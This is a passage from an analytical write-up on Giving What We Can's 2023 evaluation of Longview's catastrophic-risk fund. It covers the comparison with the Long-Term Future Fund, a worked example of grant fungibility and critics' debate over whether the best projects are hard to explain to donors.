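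The 2025 policy grants continued the themes of the previous year. Some may have been renewals, but Longview did not name the recipients in its November post. Longterm Wiki, which is partly machine-written, links one organization, Panoplia Laboratories, to the fund and describes Panoplia's work as assessing the potential for AI misuse in biology. That description matches one of the six grants, but the wiki is weak evidence that Panoplia received it.

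## What reviewers and critics found about the grantmaking

The most detailed outside evaluation of the fund is the one Townsend wrote for Giving What We Can in November 2023. Townsend was impressed by how Longview chose grants but described checking the results of only one grant. When the fund opened, critics objected that its grants would replace money from larger funders and that the best projects might be too hard to explain to the public.

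### How Giving What We Can assessed the fund

By then the fund had announced nine grants, and Townsend saw some private material on all of them. For several, this included nearly all of Longview's internal reasoning. For the rest, it was only what Longview had told donors, which generally covered fewer of the arguments.

Townsend also read papers on six grants or investigations from Longview's wider work. A donation to the fund often freed money for Longview's other grants, so the quality of those grants mattered to the fund's donors too.

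According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the team spent about 10 researcher-days, or two people working for a week, on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence.

Townsend concluded that Longview had solid procedures and usually followed them, and that the resulting grants were "plausibly" highly cost-effective. Longview's network of advisers was larger than Townsend had expected, and the advisers joined discussions of individual grants. The internal papers included the arguments for and against a grant, and the reasons one side outweighed the other.

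Townsend saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded, which is little evidence for judging how well Longview rejects projects. The papers also mentioned many occasions when Longview had coordinated with other funders, but Townsend did not examine any in detail.

Giving What We Can recommended the fund after asking whether donors had a clearly better option among those it had examined. It had originally planned to ask whether each evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that nobody could meet that test if it was taken literally. For catastrophic risks, it had examined only this fund and the LTFF. *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread (Hoeijmakers, Giving What We Can and colleagues, 2023), explains that these two were prioritised over a similar fund at Founders Pledge because Giving What We Can's donors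 gave most to the LTFF and other fundraising organisations wanted to know more about Longview.

### Two grants in more detail

Townsend described two grants without naming the recipients. One was the fund's grant to a technical project that Longview had checked with two independent advisers. Longview's staff had studied the technical details closely and explained them clearly enough for Townsend to follow. They had also considered what would happen without the grant and made a clear case that the money would be especially valuable.

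Townsend looked for missing considerations and faulty reasoning and found nothing significant. Townsend and Giving What We Can's research director, Sjir Hoeijmakers, could tell that the argument was coherent, but neither had direct experience of the technical area, so they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

The other grant was several years old and came from Longview money outside the fund. The reviewers already knew the recipient, so they could judge the reasoning themselves. Several funders wanted to support the organisation, and in such cases each may hold back, hoping the others will pay. Longview had calculated its contribution in a way meant to avoid this, although it had redacted the calculation. Its staff had also studied the organisation's own impact evaluation and considered why the organisation might not repeat its past success.

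Longview had forecast how the organisation would do on several key measures. It did not check these forecasts comprehensively in its follow-up papers, so Townsend compared them with public information and found that the organisation had matched or beaten them. This is the best evidence in the evaluation that Longview's judgement led to good results, but it comes from a single grant that the fund did not make. Townsend also noticed that Longview's notes on the people involved contained no negative points.

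### The criticisms and Longview's replies

Longview seemed to investigate some grants much more thoroughly than others, but Townsend was not sure how much of the difference came from the investigations themselves and how much from which papers Longview had shared. The larger grants tended to get more attention, which is a sensible way to use staff time.

The way Longview checks its forecasts is a more serious weakness. Longview told Townsend that it now checked them only when it renewed a grant. Funders are less likely to renew grants that have gone badly, so Longview would tend to check its successes and could overestimate how accurate its forecasts were.

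Unlike several other evaluators, including the LTFF, Longview also used neither a common measure nor a fixed funding threshold. Townsend accepted Longview's reasons for this, and Longview said it would reconsider if it began making many more grants.

Townsend criticized the public grant reports most. In nearly every case where Townsend could see the internal reasoning, Longview had considered possible harms or the case against the grant, but the reports left this out, so donors saw a more one-sided case than the grantmakers had. Townsend put much of the blame on Giving What We Can, which had written the reports, and urged Longview to be more even-handed when it took over writing them.

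The evaluation also had weaknesses. Giving What We Can had created the fund, and both it and Longview were part of Effective Ventures, a single legal entity. Giving What We Can's researchers lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks and consulted outside reviewers, from Founders Pledge and the grantmaker Effective Giving, only after writing a draft. They could not publish details of individual grants, so readers had to take much of their judgement on trust. Townsend acknowledged all of this and called the evaluation a first attempt to be improved on.

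### The comparison with the LTFF

Townsend could not say whether an extra dollar would do more good at Longview's fund or at the LTFF, but did find differences between them:

| | Longview's fund | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on AI | Smaller share of grants | Larger share of grants |
| Usual recipients | Larger organisations | Individuals and small or new projects |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
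| Chance that another funder would have paid | Higher | Lower |
| Grantmaking procedures | Less to improve | More to improve |
| Public explanations | More detailed but one-sided | Less detailed but more balanced |

The Long-Term Future Fund's problems came largely from growth. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 between March 2022 and March 2023, and one of its managers admits in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it had not stayed fast and reliable. Giving What We Can wanted it to respond to applicants sooner and record its reasoning better, but thought it had high-quality applicants and plenty of room for more money.

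Townsend warned against concluding that better procedures meant better grants. A funder can investigate a project carefully and still achieve little by paying for it if someone else would have paid anyway.

Since there was no clear winner, Giving What We Can kept very closely to its equal split of the Risks and Resilience Fund. Its listed transfers from October 2024 to July 2026 went out on different dates but total $619,455.74, £174,895.16 and €61,088.03 for each recipient fund.

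### No second evaluation

Giving What We Can never evaluated the fund again. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (Giving What We Can, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers, 2024) covered global health and animal welfare. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covered only global health but listed the fund and the LTFF among the next priorities. Both funds were closing by the time Giving What We Can turned to catastrophic risks in 2026.

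A single evaluation therefore supported the recommendation for more than two years. Giving What We Can expects grantmakers to change more slowly than individual charities. In 2024 it stopped recommending one animal charity partly because the previous year's evidence was out of date. But Longview's fund also changed a good deal, moving its AI money from technical research to policy in 2024. The nine grants it had announced before the evaluation made up only about a fifth of the money it eventually paid out.

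In December 2024 a commenter called huw asked whether Giving What We Can held funds for catastrophic risks to a lower standard. Giving What We Can had just declined to recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund after finding problems in all three of the cost-effectiveness estimates it checked. Correcting an extra zero in one estimate had cut the result from 42 to 12 times the value of giving people cash. Longview's fund had passed despite the reviewers' limited access and expertise, and huw worried that donors would assume the two recommendations rested on similar evidence.

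Townsend, who had left Giving What We Can by then, replied that the organization aimed to find the best option for each set of values, which need not be the one with the most research behind it. A donor who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously might still prefer Longview's fund to a better-studied health charity. Townsend also feared that warning labels could make the funds look worse than they were.

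This is a fair defence of recommending the fund, but it does not fully answer huw's concern about what donors would assume. The reviewers could show that Founders Pledge's estimates did not reliably support the numerical threshold it had set. They could not have found the same kind of error at Longview, which had no such threshold.

### Whose project does the donor pay for?

When the fund made a grant, a larger funder might respond by giving less to the same organisation. Townsend and colleagues accepted at the launch that this problem, known as fungibility, would affect many of the grants.

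In a hypothetical case, the fund gives $100,000 to an AI research group that a large foundation had planned to support. The foundation cuts its own grant by $100,000 and gives the money to the next project on its list, a biosecurity lab. The research group has the same budget it would have had without the fund, while the lab has an extra $100,000. The fund's report describes AI research, but the effect of its donors' money is the work the lab does with that extra $100,000.

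The cost of this depends on how good the lab is. Suppose the research group does 10 units of good with every $10,000 and the lab does 8. The donors expected 100 units and got 80. If the foundation had withdrawn only $60,000, the research group would have gained $40,000 and the lab $60,000, which gives 40 + 48 = 88 units. In general, each dollar given to the fund achieves

(1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *b*

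where *d* is the share of the grant that the foundation withdraws, *a* is the good that a dollar does at the fund's recipient, and *b* is the good it does at the foundation's next choice. When *d* is close to 1, it hardly matters how well the fund chose its recipient.

Townsend and colleagues gave several reasons not to worry. They thought it was good to free up money for other funders with similar aims. They expected many organisations to prefer support from a large pool of donors, which would leave big foundations to pay for more specialised work. They also argued that plenty of good projects still lacked money, noting that the FTX Future Fund, then a major funder in the field, had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round. In the example, *b* would be nearly as high as *a*.

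The 4% figure is weak support for the argument that good projects were going unfunded, because a low acceptance rate does not show that the rejected projects were good. The Future Fund collapsed that November, along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. This made money scarcer, which probably strengthened the argument.

These replies don't help donors who don't share the large funder's values. If the donors in the example care mainly about AI and think the lab does only 2 units of good per $10,000, they get 20 units instead of the 100 they expected. Townsend and colleagues acknowledged that such donors might not want to give to the fund. Giving What We Can later suggested that donors check whether they agreed with Open Philanthropy's grants, but noted that many of Longview's own recommendations were not public. Donors could therefore check only part of what they might end up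 supporting.

A reader of Giving What We Can's announcement of the 2023 results raised a similar problem with The Humane League, an animal charity. Open Philanthropy had given it $8.3 million in 2023 but spent only about 10% of its money on animal welfare. If Open Philanthropy gave the charity less because other people gave more, those donors might mostly be funding work to help humans. The reader later asked Lewis Bollard, who runs Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, and came away thinking donors need not worry much. A large funder may have a separate budget for each cause, and any money it saves would then stay within that cause.

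Displacement probably varied a lot among the fund's AI grants. It was more likely for ARC Evals, where the fund paid only a small part of the budget, than for the European groups, which slower funders had less chance to support before the deadline.

### Are the best projects hard to explain?

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, raised the other objection in the comments on the launch announcement. Sempere thought that an easily understood fund might attract more donors but would have to turn down some good opportunities, and suspected that these would include the best ones.

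Another commenter, Linch, replied that the loss would be smaller than it seemed, because a skilled grantmaker who found an excellent project that was hard to explain could pass it to another funder. Sempere called this a good point. Caleb Parikh added that such projects already had good options in the LTFF and the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which let selected individuals make grants with the fund's money.

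Townsend had looked through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, and thought that a significant amount of what they supported would be easy enough to explain, so the fund would not run short of suitable projects. Townsend also expected some organisations to prefer money from a fund with many donors and a clear public case, and reported that Parikh and a reviewer at Open Philanthropy agreed. For those organisations, legibility could make a grant more effective. Linch found this the most exciting reason for the fund to exist.

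Referring projects to another funder works only while that funder is willing and able to pay. Both of Parikh's examples later closed, the FTX programme within months and the LTFF in 2026. Longview could still take unusual projects to its wealthier donors, so the legibility test limited what small donors could support more than it limited what Longview could support.

In 2022, Townsend was inclined to agree with Sempere that some of the LTFF's small grants might be more cost-effective than the typical grant from Longview's new fund. Townsend withdrew this view in a footnote to the 2023 evaluation, after studying both funds more closely. The evaluation found neither fund clearly better. Townsend still thought that requiring legibility could make grants less cost-effective, and that Longview's fund was not ideal for donors who expected the best projects to be hard to explain.
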